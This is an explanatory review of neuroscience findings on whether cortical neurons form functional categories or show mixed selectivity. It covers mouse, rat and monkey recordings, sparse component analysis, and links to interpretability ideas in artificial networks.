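Average firing rates can be arranged in a table with one row per neuron and one column per condition. Each column is an activity pattern, and each row is one neuron's *response profile*. A response profile is also a point in a space with one axis per condition. Kaufman and colleagues call a population *categorical* if these points form distinct clusters, so that many neurons have nearly the same profile, and *category-free* if they do not. They expect most real populations to lie somewhere between the two.

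Whether the neurons cluster is separate from how many axes their patterns span. The lever task, with tone a and rule b, allows all four combinations of clustered or unclustered neurons and few or many axes. The number of axes excludes the common offset.

| | Patterns span two axes | Patterns span three axes |
|---|---|---|
| **Categorical** | half the neurons fire at 10 + 4a, half at 10 + 4b | four groups, each firing in only one of the four conditions |
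| **Category-free** | 10 + pa + qb, with p and q random for each neuron | 10 + pa + qb + g·ab, with p, q and g random for each neuron |

In a large population, both codes in the left column put the four patterns at the corners of a square. The two codes differ only by a rotation, so a linear readout works equally well with either if the noise is independent and equally large in every neuron.

Tight clusters do limit dimensionality. A table has as many independent columns as independent rows, so eight groups of identical neurons can span at most eight dimensions, counting the offset, and could not produce the 24 that Rigotti and colleagues estimated from their monkeys.

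### Clusters that arise by chance

Clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data have none. The common k-means method places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It will divide even a single round cloud of points into k clusters.

The *silhouette score* measures how well separated clusters are. For each point, let u be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and v its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (v − u) / max(u, v), and the silhouette score is the average over all points. Tight clusters that lie far apart score close to 1. But points spread evenly along a line score about 0.63 if each half of the line is treated as a cluster, so no fixed threshold separates real clusters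 from arbitrary divisions.

Researchers therefore compare the score with a *null distribution*, the range of scores that the same procedure gives for simulated neurons without clusters. The simulated neurons need to form a cloud of points with the same overall shape as the real one. If neurons that prefer a stimulus on the left also tend to prefer a choice to the left, the cloud is elongated, and an elongated cloud splits more cleanly than a round one. If the simulation left out this correlation, the elongation would look like clustering.

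A population that fails to beat the null may still have weak clusters. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and advise checking how strong a cluster would have to be for the test to detect it. Suppose two groups of neurons differ in their sensitivity to two variables, and the experimenter measures eight. Measurement error scatters the neurons in each group along all eight axes, so two neurons from the same group are typically twice as far apart as they would be if only two variables were measured, while the difference between the groups stays the same.

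### Parietal and orbitofrontal neurons in rats

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of five rats. This region, towards the back of the brain, receives many kinds of input. The rats judged the rate of a series of flashes, clicks or both at once, and reported their judgement by going to one of two ports.

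The researchers treated each neuron as a direction given by its sensitivity to the task variables. They measured the angles between each neuron and its nearest neighbours and compared them with the same angles for random directions. If the neurons formed clusters, their angles would be smaller. The researchers found no evidence of categories, and task preferences and response time courses were scattered at random across the neurons.

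The population also used different dimensions while the rat was deciding and while it was moving. Raposo and colleagues suggest that a single network serves both purposes and that the rest of the brain decodes it according to what the animal needs at the time. In their review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) add that a linear classifier could easily decode the population, although neurons purely selective for the choice or for the type of stimulus were rare.

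*Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) came to the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that is important for judging value. Rats performed a task that combined perceptual judgements with decisions about reward. The researchers first grouped neurons by their response profiles, without specifying any variables, and then compared each group with the quantities in a simple model of how the rats chose. Each group matched one quantity, such as the rat's confidence in its decision.

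They also identified neurons by where their axons lead. Those that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, carried one variable, the overall value of an option. According to Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), these cells became more active when the expected reward was low. If neurons that respond in similar ways also project to the same areas, a downstream area could receive one variable through its wiring, without having to learn weights over a mixed population.

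Hirokawa and colleagues propose that frontal neurons form a "sparse and overcomplete representation" of the features that matter to the region. Interpretability researchers describe their dictionaries in the same words, but in this proposal each dictionary entry is a kind of neuron. This is the simplest form of the strong feature hypothesis, because one could find the features by recording from cells one at a time. Each feature has its own group of neurons, so there is no superposition.

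The two studies examined different regions, tasks and animals, so both could be right. A third rat experiment, which Kaufman and colleagues review, shows that a cluster of neurons need not specialize in one variable. The rats saw flashes and heard clicks that indicated the probability and size of the reward at each of two ports. Neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex formed clear clusters, but the researchers could decode every task variable, including reward history and the rat's choice, from every cluster.

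Some populations are organised into categories for one variable but not for others. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Separate groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, selectivity for the side of the body and for imagined versus attempted movement was mixed at random.

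Even when a cluster appears to have one meaning, the meaning researchers assign to it depends on which candidates they considered. Christensen, Ott and Kepecs (2022), in *Cognition and the single neuron*, observe that frontal neurons' activity correlates with "endless numbers of behavioral and task features". A good match between a cluster's activity and confidence is therefore convincing only if the main alternatives match less well.

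### One task in 43 regions

Lorenzo Posani, Shuqi Wang, Samuel Muscinelli, Liam Paninski and Stefano Fusi avoided some of the differences between earlier studies by using one species, one task and one method of analysis. Their paper appeared in *Nature* on 15 July 2026. According to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, it covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trains mice on a standard task and records with Neuropixels, thin probes with many electrodes.

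In the task, a picture appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse gets water if it turns a wheel the correct way to move the picture to the centre. At the start of each session, the picture is equally likely to appear on either side. After that, blocks of trials with 80% of the pictures on the left alternate with blocks with 80% on the right.

Posani, Wang and colleagues built the response profiles with a regression model, described in the 2024 preprint of the paper, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. The model predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables at once: the type of block, the side and contrast of the picture, the mouse's choice, its outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. Its coefficients could change over the course of a trial. To keep the number of parameters low, the coefficients of all neurons were combinations of a few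 shared time courses.

Summing the coefficients over time gave each neuron one number per variable, making it a point in an eight-dimensional space. The researchers ran k-means on each region's neurons and compared the silhouette score with scores for data simulated from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They excluded neurons for which the model's predictions were hardly better than the neuron's average response to each condition.

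Only a few regions, all primary sensory areas, had clusters. In the rest of the cortex, the neurons formed a single cloud. When the researchers pooled neurons from several regions, clusters appeared that followed the brain's large-scale organisation. Regions with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar average profiles, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that the team could tell which brain module a neuron belonged to from its responses with surprising accuracy. Posani compares this to a voter map where whole areas lean one way but neighbours still disagree.

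Earlier studies may have overcounted specialists because of their recording methods. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Paninski argues that lowering a single electrode into the brain can miss the quieter neighbours of a specialised cell. Anne Churchland co-wrote the parietal study in rats and helped produce the mouse recordings, but took no part in this analysis. She said that a less structured brain should be easier to organise because axons need not find precise targets.

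### What the survey could have missed

The survey covers parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, where Hirokawa and colleagues found categories of neurons in rats. It found no clusters there in mice, but this is only weak evidence against such categories. None of the eight variables is the value of an option or the animal's confidence, and the reward for a correct turn did not vary in a way that would separate neurons with different sensitivities to value. Two groups of neurons that differ only in their response to value could therefore occupy the same part of the eight-dimensional space.

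The list of variables may also have made sensory neurons look more specialised than they are. The picture varied only in side and contrast, so a neuron in the visual cortex had little chance to show other preferences. Vaccari and colleagues warn more generally that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested enough.

Noise could also explain a missing cluster. The model accounted for about 16% of the variance in an average neuron's activity, and 13,733 neurons in 43 regions average about 320 per region, before the researchers excluded the poorly predicted ones. Errors in the coefficients blur clusters into something like the simulated cloud. The method did find clusters in the primary sensory areas, so it can detect strong ones, but it may be less sensitive in regions where the task variables explain less of the activity.

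The coefficients also describe only the separate effects of the eight variables, like p and q in the formula for the lever task, and leave out interactions like g. A region could therefore have a single cloud of profiles and still contain distinct groups of neurons that respond to different combinations of variables.

All of the results come from one task. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations, where neuromodulators have a greater influence. The team also wants to know whether neurons specialise more in some tasks than in others, and is working with a group at Caltech to see whether the results hold in humans.

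### From "always high-dimensional" to "highly separable"

The preprint was titled *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional: how the neural code changes along the cortical hierarchy*. The published title is *Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy*. The claim about neurons stayed the same, but the claim about the patterns changed from the number of dimensions to how easily a linear readout can separate the conditions.

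The preprint already contained both measures. The one based on principal components rose from the sensory regions towards the cognitive ones. The other was shattering dimensionality, which the preprint describes as a measure of how many different classifications a linear readout can solve. It was above 90% of its maximum in every region. "Always high-dimensional" fits only the second result.

A common way to count dimensions from principal components is to square the total variance and divide by the sum of the squared variances, so that weak axes count for little. For the bent square from the lever task, with an interaction of g = 1, the variances along the three axes are 16, 16 and 1, and the count is 33² / 513, or about 2.1. Even with a count this close to 2, a readout can still tell press from hold if the noise is low.

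This also explains how a clustered sensory region can have almost maximal separability. The differences between clusters produce a few strong axes, and the variation among neurons within each cluster adds many weak ones. Posani and colleagues derived a mathematical relation in which stronger clustering lowers the maximum dimensionality measured from principal components, and the recordings were consistent with it.

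How strongly separability above 90% supports interaction terms depends on what counts as solving a classification. If the effects of context, reward and action only added in the monkey task of Bernardi and colleagues, a linear readout could perfectly solve just seven of the 35 dichotomies, or 20%. But it would correctly classify seven of the eight conditions in another 24 dichotomies and six in the remaining four, so its average accuracy without noise would be 89%. Counting perfectly solved dichotomies would therefore distinguish this additive code from one with strong interactions, but average accuracy or a lenient threshold for success would barely distinguish them.

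The new title is therefore more accurate, though the press release still uses the older language. In the release, Fusi says that the same "high-dimensional representations" can serve many tasks.

### Variables that vary together

A neuron can look mixed because two variables are correlated in the animal's behaviour. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 pulses per second when a mouse runs and at 2 when it rests, wherever the mouse is. If the mouse runs 80% of the time when it is near the walls but only 20% of the time when it is in the centre, the neuron's average rate is 8.4 near the walls and 3.6 in the centre. An experimenter who tests running and location separately will find that the neuron seems to respond to both.

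Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, measured how often this might happen in the hippocampus. They used 64 recording sessions from 16 mice freely exploring an arena. The recordings track the fluorescence of a calcium indicator, which brightens when a cell is active. The researchers compared each neuron's activity with 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction, rearing, freezing and contact with objects.

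For each pair of a neuron and a variable, the researchers computed the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent, and a fair coin toss carries one bit. Fluorescence and behaviour both change slowly, so they can line up by chance. To test for this, the researchers shifted one signal in time by random amounts, moving the end of the recording to the beginning, and recomputed the information. This keeps both signals slow but breaks the relation between them. The researchers counted a relation as real if the pair had at least 0.04 bits of mutual information and passed this test at p = 0.001.

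By this standard, 25.8% of the neurons were selective for at least one variable, counting each neuron once per session. Of these, 19.0%, or 1,480, were selective for two or more. Pospelov and colleagues then checked each neuron's pairs of variables in four steps and applied the first that fitted:

1. If one variable was part of another or nearly duplicated it, as freezing is part of resting, a preset rule kept only one.
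2. If the neuron responded to both position and a zone such as the corners, they merged the two when the neuron's preferred place lay in that zone. Otherwise they kept only position.
3. If the two variables were not significantly related, they kept both.
4. For the remaining pairs, they computed the conditional mutual information, which measures whether one variable is still informative about the neuron when the other is known.

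In the example, the fourth step would remove location, because the neuron's rate during running is 10 both near the walls and in the centre.

After these steps, 868 neurons were still selective for more than one variable. The researchers conclude that correlations in behaviour explained 41.4% of the apparent mixed selectivity. However, most of the reduction came from the first two steps, whose results depend largely on how the experimenters defined their variables. Running and resting are defined by speed, so a neuron that responds to both "running" and "speed" is not clearly mixed, and it is sensible to count it once. Another rule applies to neurons that appear selective for both body direction and head direction, which are different variables but closely related when a mouse moves freely. The rule always keeps body direction and discards head direction, without testing whether the neuron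 responds to head direction.

The fourth step does test this. It applied to 260 pairs, and both variables remained informative in 92.7% of them, so it removed a selectivity in only about 19 pairs. By this measure, correlated behaviour explains little of the mixing. The remaining mixing is also unlikely to be an artefact of the procedure. In simulations of neurons that responded to only one variable, 4.5% appeared to respond to two or more, compared with 11.2% of the selective neurons in the recordings.

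Pospelov and colleagues suggest that complex computation depends on small groups of mixed neurons rather than on widespread mixing. This seems to conflict with the mouse survey, but the two studies counted differently. Pospelov and colleagues count a neuron with one strong preference and several weak ones as selective for a single variable if the weak ones fall below 0.04 bits, while the survey's profiles include all of the neuron's coefficients. Rigotti and colleagues showed that a decoder can recover a variable from a population even when no neuron has an average preference for it, so neurons below the threshold may matter.

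### Correlations in controlled tasks

In the 2013 monkey experiment, both tasks used the same pairs of objects, so a response to the objects could not be mistaken for a response to the task. Unequal numbers of trials would not create an interaction term, because the analysis averages each condition separately. If a neuron's true response is a sum of separate effects, its averages will be too. This check is often impossible in a free arena, because some behaviors, such as running and freezing, never occur together.

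Even in a controlled task, an unmeasured variable could still produce an apparent interaction if it depended on the combination of conditions. For example, if the animal in the lever task tensed its arm whenever it was about to press, a neuron that responded only to muscle tension would seem to respond to a combination of tone and rule. Pospelov and colleagues acknowledge that their method, too, can correct only for measured variables.

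The mouse survey lies between these cases. Because 80% of the pictures in a block appear on one side, block and side have a correlation of 0.6. When a mouse usually chooses correctly, side is also correlated with choice, and choice largely determines how the wheel moves. The regression handles these correlations better than separate tests would, because it fits all eight variables together and measures what each explains beyond the others.

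But when variables are correlated, it is harder to tell which one a neuron responds to. If choice and wheel speed had a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the error in their coefficients would be about ten times as large as if they were uncorrelated. A neuron that responded only to choice could then get a sizeable coefficient for wheel speed as well. Across a region, such errors would make a cluster of choice neurons look like a continuous spread. Correlations among the survey's variables might therefore have hidden specialists and made the cortex look more category-free than it is.

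### One meaning per neuron or per direction

In the regions where the survey is right, neurons don't fall into a short list of types that a person could label. This rules out a dictionary in which each neuron, or each group of similar neurons, stands for one feature, but directions across many neurons could still each have one meaning.

The sparse linear picture predicts that neurons will not fall into categories if its features are not aligned with individual neurons. A neuron's sensitivity to a feature is its entry in that feature's direction. If the directions are random in a space of several hundred neurons, these entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The neurons' sensitivity profiles then form the same kind of cloud as the simulated neurons in the survey's null distribution, even though the activity consists entirely of features with clear meanings.

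Random nonlinear mixing also gives a cloud without clusters, so the survey cannot tell the two apart. A categorical population would not establish the strong hypothesis either, since each cluster can carry every task variable, as happened in the rats. Clustering only groups neurons that behave alike. To learn what a cluster contributes, an experimenter would have to silence it and see which abilities suffer, as researchers do with clusters of units in artificial networks.

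Averaging also discards information that could distinguish a sum of sparse features from random mixing. If a feature is rarely active, the population's activity should move along that feature's direction on those few occasions and hardly at all otherwise. Testing this requires the activity at each moment and a method that identifies directions rather than groups of neurons.

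## Extracting sparse components from prefrontal recordings

In *The neuronal implementation of representational geometry in primate prefrontal cortex*, Lin, Nieder and Jacob (2023) searched for such directions in recordings from two monkeys. Their method, *sparse component analysis*, describes a population's activity as a sum of a few components. Each component has a time course and a list of *loadings*, which give its strength in each neuron. Together the loadings form a direction in activity space, which is an atom in the sense used for artificial networks.

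### Remembering a number through a distraction

The monkeys saw between one and four dots for half a second, remembered the number for two and a half seconds, and then saw a test picture. They released a bar if the number of dots matched, and otherwise kept holding it until the matching number appeared. In 80% of trials, another picture of one to four dots appeared for half a second in the middle of the delay. Its number was independent of the first and test numbers, so it didn't help with the task. Nothing in the picture marked it as a distractor, so the monkeys had to keep track of how far the trial had gone.

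The researchers recorded 467 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex over 78 sessions, without selecting cells for their responses, and pooled them into one population. The four sample numbers and four distractor numbers combine into 16 conditions. The researchers averaged the firing rates over the trials of each condition in steps of a tenth of a second.

They then split each neuron's activity into four parts, much as the formula for the lever task does. The part that depends only on time in the trial accounted for 72.7% of the variance. The sample number accounted for 8.7%, the distractor number for 5.8%, and the interaction of the two for 12.9%. The sample and distractor parts may vary over time.

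Interaction terms thus make up nearly half of the variance that depends on the numbers, but this probably overstates their importance because noise in the averages spreads over all 15 independent differences among the 16 conditions. Nine of those differences belong to the interaction, and only three each to the sample and the distractor.

### Why the axes need an extra assumption

Suppose four neurons hold a number in memory across two delays. The table gives invented loadings for these neurons on two pairs of components. In one pair, each component signals the number during a different delay. In the other pair, one component signals it in the same way during both delays, and the other reverses its response between them.

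| Neuron | First delay only | Second delay only | Both delays | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Sum of absolute loadings | 7 | 7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Both pairs of components reconstruct every neuron's activity exactly, because one is a 45-degree rotation of the other, and any other rotation would work equally well. Yet the two pairs suggest different mechanisms. In one, the memory passes from one group of cells to another, and in the other, a lasting memory coexists with one that changes sign. The distances between activity patterns are the same in both, so the geometry does not distinguish the mechanisms.

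Principal component analysis settles the matter by convention, taking the axis with the most variance first. Lin and colleagues instead minimise

reconstruction error + α × (sum of absolute loadings) + 0.01 × (sum of squared loadings)

while holding each time course at a fixed length, since otherwise the loadings could shrink at no cost. They chose α and the number of components by cross-validation. In the example, rotation changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sum of squares. Only the sum of absolute loadings differs, at 14 for the separate delays and 19.8 for the other pair, so the method would choose the separate delays.

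The penalty can distinguish between sets of axes only if the neurons' loadings lie more along some axes than others. If the four neurons instead had loadings of (4, 0), (0, 4), (2.8, 2.8) and (2.8, −2.8), the sum would be 19.3 both before and after the rotation. In a large population whose loadings follow a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction, the penalty is about the same for every rotation, so the resulting axes reflect chance.

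A feature with a random direction gives just such a cloud, so this method would miss it even if the feature had a perfectly clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders instead limit how many atoms are active, and each atom may involve any number of neurons. *Sparse component analysis*, as Lin and colleagues use it, thus tests a more demanding idea than the strong feature hypothesis does, namely that features lie close to the axes of individual neurons. (Sparse coding in neuroscience first took neurons to be the sparse factors behind natural images, whereas work on language models such as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats neurons as the data and features as the factors.)

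Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that, under idealised conditions, a network with enough dimensions that is trained to classify its inputs recovers the variables behind those inputs only up to an unknown linear mixture. Individual neurons would then almost certainly have mixed selectivity. Undoing the mixture requires an extra assumption, such as that only a few variables are active at a time and no two such sparse combinations produce the same activity. In simulations where the true variables were known, dictionary learning recovered them with a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active. That real data come from a sparse process of this kind remains an assumption, and Zhou and Klindt suggest that neither data nor theory may be able to settle whether it is true.

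### Three components for one remembered number

Lin and colleagues needed three components to describe the sample number. They named them after the periods in which they were active.

| | Sensory | Memory | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | while the sample is visible | first delay | second delay, after the distractor |
| Dominant neurons | 36 | 28 | 28 |
| Their share of the component's squared loadings | 88% | 82% | 87% |
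| Similarity to the matching distractor component (cosine) | 0.69 | 0.57 | no match |
| Typical time constant of the dominant neurons | 165 ms | 127 ms | 338 ms |

A neuron counts as dominant if its loading exceeds two standard deviations. Each group of dominant neurons contains 6–8% of the recorded neurons, and no two groups share more than three. The shares in the third row probably overstate how concentrated the code is, because the penalty has shrunk the weak loadings.

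Decoding gives better evidence. A decoder using only the dominant neurons identified the sample number with almost the same pattern of successes and failures over time as a decoder using the whole population. The remaining cells also carried information about the number, but in a form that changed rapidly even within a single delay.

The memory neurons carried the sample number in the first delay, but only the recovery neurons carried it in the second. A decoder trained to read the number in both delays relied on 58 neurons, close to the total for separate decoders of the first delay (23) and the second (36). A lasting memory therefore seems to be the sum of two successive ones, like the left-hand pair in the invented example.

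The distractor number had its own sensory and memory components, which drew on many of the same neurons as the sample's. A decoder trained on the sample number also worked on the distractor. The shared memory direction is therefore better described as encoding "the number shown most recently" rather than "the number to remember". Only the sample had a recovery component, which held its number until the test appeared. This component was active even in trials without a distractor, perhaps because the monkeys had learned to expect one.

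Each component represents the sample number in combination with a phase of the task, and none represents it throughout the trial. Lin and colleagues suggest that long training may have strengthened the nonlinear mixture of the sample number with the context of the second delay.

The interaction between sample and distractor yielded a single component, which was strongest when the two numbers were the same. Its loadings did not overlap with those of the other components, so the researchers attribute it to a dedicated group of cells that respond to a repeated number. This interaction term corresponds to a direction, involves few neurons and is easy to interpret. However, sixteen conditions allow up to nine interaction axes at each moment, and the method may have dropped others that were too weak to survive cross-validation.

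Splitting the activity by variable beforehand could have imposed some of this order, so the researchers also applied the method to average firing rates in the second delay without the split. They again got one component for the sample and one for the distractor. The 16 patterns formed an uneven grid whose two directions lined up with these components, whereas the principal components cut across the grid.

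### Whether the axes belong to the brain

To check that noise had not produced the components, Lin and colleagues created 1,000 artificial populations in which each neuron was a random weighted mixture of all the real ones. This mixing keeps the distances between activity patterns but makes the distribution of loadings nearly Gaussian. The real loadings were sparser than those of the artificial populations (p < 0.001). The real components were also more concentrated in time (p = 0.002), overlapped less (p = 0.003) and showed less reversal in their response to number (p = 0.030).

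A method might also favour components that are active one after another, whatever the data. The researchers tested this by building synthetic neurons with sparse loadings on three components that were active throughout the trial. The analysis recovered those components rather than a sequence.

The Gaussian comparison does not rule out the possibility that a few neurons respond strongly to number, most respond weakly, and each neuron's mixture of components is random. The loadings would then have heavy tails along every axis, and no axis would be special. But strong neurons would often be strong on two components at once, and the recordings show little sign of this. Memory and recovery each had 28 dominant neurons. If the loadings were independent, about two neurons would be in both groups, but the researchers found none with high loadings on both.

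As a check, the researchers measured how long each cell's random fluctuations in spiking lasted in the period before the sample appeared, information the method did not use. The recovery neurons' fluctuations lasted about twice as long as those of the other two groups, and their distribution differed from that of randomly chosen prefrontal cells (p = 0.002). Slow fluctuations are plausible in cells that hold a memory. The sensory and memory neurons did not differ from random samples on this measure, so the check supports the recovery axis more than the other two.

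Lin and colleagues also give an anatomical reason to expect sparse loadings. A cortical neuron has around 10,000 dendritic spines, the small protrusions where most of its excitatory inputs arrive, while a region like the human prefrontal cortex has about a billion neurons. A downstream cell can receive input from only a tiny fraction of them. But the decoders in this study worked well with less than a twentieth of 10,000 neurons. If every prefrontal neuron carried some information about the number, a cell connected to a random sample of them could still decode it. The researchers argue that the limit on connections makes a dense code wasteful, but it does not rule one out.

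The recurrent network simulation has a similar limitation. The network reproduced the activity slightly better when the loadings were sparse, and better still when the sparse axes matched those in the recordings. Training penalised the network's connections, so the advantage of sparse loadings may depend on that penalty.

Finding the same components in different animals would be stronger evidence, and so would showing that monkeys fail only after a distraction when the recovery neurons are silenced. Zhou and Klindt compared single neurons across animals in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area that helps recognise objects. They asked whether neurons with responses that were easier to interpret in one macaque had closer counterparts in another. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.14 in the two directions, and neither was statistically significant.

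### Sparse in time: a later study of motor cortex

Sparseness can also be an assumption about when components are active. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) used a method with the same name to look for components, called factors, that are inactive most of the time. This is closer to a sparse autoencoder. Each of two monkeys pressed on a fixed handle to set the height of a Pac-Man icon and catch an approaching path of dots. The task has a single output, forward force, but catching the dots required about a dozen force profiles, from steady pressure to fast oscillation.

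The researchers recorded 1,257 motor cortex neurons in one monkey and found about 26 factors. In the other, they recorded 864 neurons and found about 24. On average, a factor was active in 3 of 12 force profiles in one animal and in 4.9 of 11 in the other. Many factors recurred in new combinations. For example, a slow wave of force engaged the factors used for a slow rise and then those used for a slow fall.

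A linear readout could decode the monkeys' force almost perfectly along one direction, but this direction captured at most 13% of the population's variance in one animal and 7% in the other. No factor tracked force throughout, so force, like the remembered number, did not have a component of its own. Amematsro and colleagues interpret groups of factors as "subskills", such as raising the force slowly, which is a looser interpretation than one concept per atom.

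As a control, they applied the method to motor units, each of which is a spinal neuron and the muscle fibres it drives. It found no sparse factors there, even when they strengthened the preference for sparseness. But four principal components captured 90% of the variance in the motor units, while it took more than 75 components to do the same in motor cortex. An artificial population with as many dimensions as the cortex and no sparse factors would be a stricter control. There is also evidence from motor cortex that does not depend on the method. Activity during steady pressure and during fast oscillation shared few dimensions, whereas activity during slow waves and slow ramps shared most of their dimensions.

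### Can a part of the population have its own content?

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston uses mixed selectivity to argue against a common picture of how brains compute. In this picture, each step of an algorithm has its own content, each content has its own physical part of the brain (its *vehicle*), and causal links between the parts carry out the steps. Burnston finds this picture in Nicholas Shea's 2018 account of representation.

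One of Burnston's main examples is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys saw moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to respond to the motion or the colour. Most of the prefrontal neurons responded to a combination of motion, colour, cue and choice. Shea proposes one vehicle for the context and another for the input, with motion and colour as its two dimensions. Burnston asks why there should not be separate vehicles for motion and colour, or a single one with three dimensions. He sees no fact that would settle this, because every cell contributes to every measure and the analysis describes each state in terms of the whole population. He also rejects a division into successive stages, because the population has a position on all the axes at every moment.

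The natural reply is that a direction can carry a content even if no single cell does, as in the earlier example of two linearly mixed neurons whose sum followed the tone and whose difference followed the rule. Such a direction is as physical as a group of cells, since it consists of firing rates and the connections that weight them. Burnston accepts much of this. On his view, contents have distinct vehicles if changes in them have distinct effects on the population's dynamics and those effects let the animal perform its task. He adds that this can be true even when the contents involve exactly the same cells.

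Researchers still disagree about whether the brain favours one set of directions. The number-memory results weaken Burnston's case. Principal component analysis gives nearly every cell some weight on every component, whatever the wiring, so the finding that all cells contribute may reflect the analysis rather than the brain. Lin and colleagues found uneven loadings, which could favour one division over another, and their components are active in succession. But the sensory and memory cells carry first the sample and then the distractor, so even in these results, contents do not match groups of neurons one to one.

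The reply works for separate variables but not for combinations of them. In the experiment by Mante and colleagues, let m and k be +1 or −1 for the direction that motion and colour indicate, and let c be +1 when motion matters and −1 when colour does. The correct choice is

choice = ½(m + k) + ½c(m − k)

A linear readout can get at most seven of the eight combinations right if the population has only directions for m, k and c. Getting all eight right requires either further components for the interaction or dynamics that create the interaction over time. Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network that used dynamics. The cue changed how the network's activity evolved, so the same motion signal had a lasting effect in one context and faded in the other.

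Such components, if the population has them, could be easy to interpret. The formula can be rewritten as the sum of one component for "motion, when motion matters" and another for "colour, when colour matters", each silent in the other context. The recovery component found by Lin and colleagues is similar, since it holds the sample number only after the distraction. But a dictionary of such components, like the lookup table for pairs of objects, grows with every added context and has no entry for what "motion" has in common across contexts.

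## Artificial networks trained on several tasks

It is hard to tell from recordings alone whether a brain area favours one set of directions, because researchers cannot train the same monkey twice under different conditions or delete a single direction from its cortical activity. They can do both with an artificial network, and they can also record every unit.

### Clusters of units and shared directions

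In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single networks on 20 tasks like those given to monkeys, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering one through a delay. The networks were recurrent, so their units feed back into one another and can hold information over time. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reuses this design and describes it as having 256 recurrent units, each of whose activity moves towards a fixed function of its total input with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. This function, the softplus log(1 + eˣ), is always positive and resembles the curve that relates a real neuron's input current to its firing rate.

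After training, the units fell into clusters, each active in some tasks and quiet in others. Clustering depended on the activation function; networks whose units used tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, learned the same kinds of task without forming clear clusters.

The second study, *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023), looked at directions instead of units. Johnston and Fusi made the input about as mixed as they could. One network turned five continuous variables into activity in which each unit responded to particular combinations of values, and only about 4% of units responded to any one stimulus. This activity had about 190 dimensions, measured from its principal components, compared with five for the original variables.

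A second network received this input and learned several yes-or-no classifications at once. Each classification divided the five-dimensional space of variables with a randomly placed flat boundary, so the right answer depended on a weighted sum of the variables. Johnston and Fusi found that with only one classification, activity in the layer just before the outputs collapsed onto a line. With two, it mostly lay in a plane that encoded two weighted sums of the variables. With at least as many classifications as variables, the layer had a fully abstract geometry, in which readouts trained on half of the space worked on the other half. The result also held with reinforcement learning, and when only a minority of the tasks were closely related to the variables.

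The design of the tasks largely explains this. Each output is a linear readout, and each correct answer depends on one weighted sum, so a single direction is enough for each task. The five sums are independent, so together they determine all five variables. The interaction terms in the input don't help with any of the tasks, so training does not favor keeping them. In the lever task, however, no flat boundary separates press from hold, so a network trained on it must keep an interaction.

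Random boundaries also leave the axes undetermined, because the network has to keep the five-dimensional space but any rotated set of axes within it serves the tasks equally well. Each variable has a direction, as the weak linear representation hypothesis requires, but nothing in the activity identifies those five directions as the basic units of the representation.

### Why a unit would carry one variable

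Minimizing energy can single out a set of axes. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, considered units with nonnegative activity in a population that minimizes its energy, defined as average squared activity.

In the lever task, with all four combinations of tone a and rule b equally common, one unit could follow the tone, as 5 + 5a, and another the rule, as 5 + 5b. Each unit's activity is 0 or 10, so its average squared activity is 50, and the total for the two units is 100. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives two mixed units, roughly 7.1 + 3.5a + 3.5b and 7.1 + 3.5a − 3.5b. The distances between the four patterns stay the same, so a linear readout works equally well. But each mixed unit needs a higher baseline to keep its activity from going below zero when both variables lower it, which raises the total to 150.

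For independent variables that range from −L to L with variance σ², the energy of any such linear code is

energy = (1 + L²/σ²)·C + L²·Σ |Mⱼₖ|·|Mⱼₗ|

C is the total variance of the population, Mⱼₖ is the weight of variable k in unit j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different variables within each unit. The energy for a fixed C is lowest when the sum is zero, which happens only when every unit depends on at most one variable. Whittington and colleagues extended the result to networks that receive only a mixture of the variables and must reconstruct it, as long as the mixing keeps the variables at right angles and the size of the readout weights is fixed.

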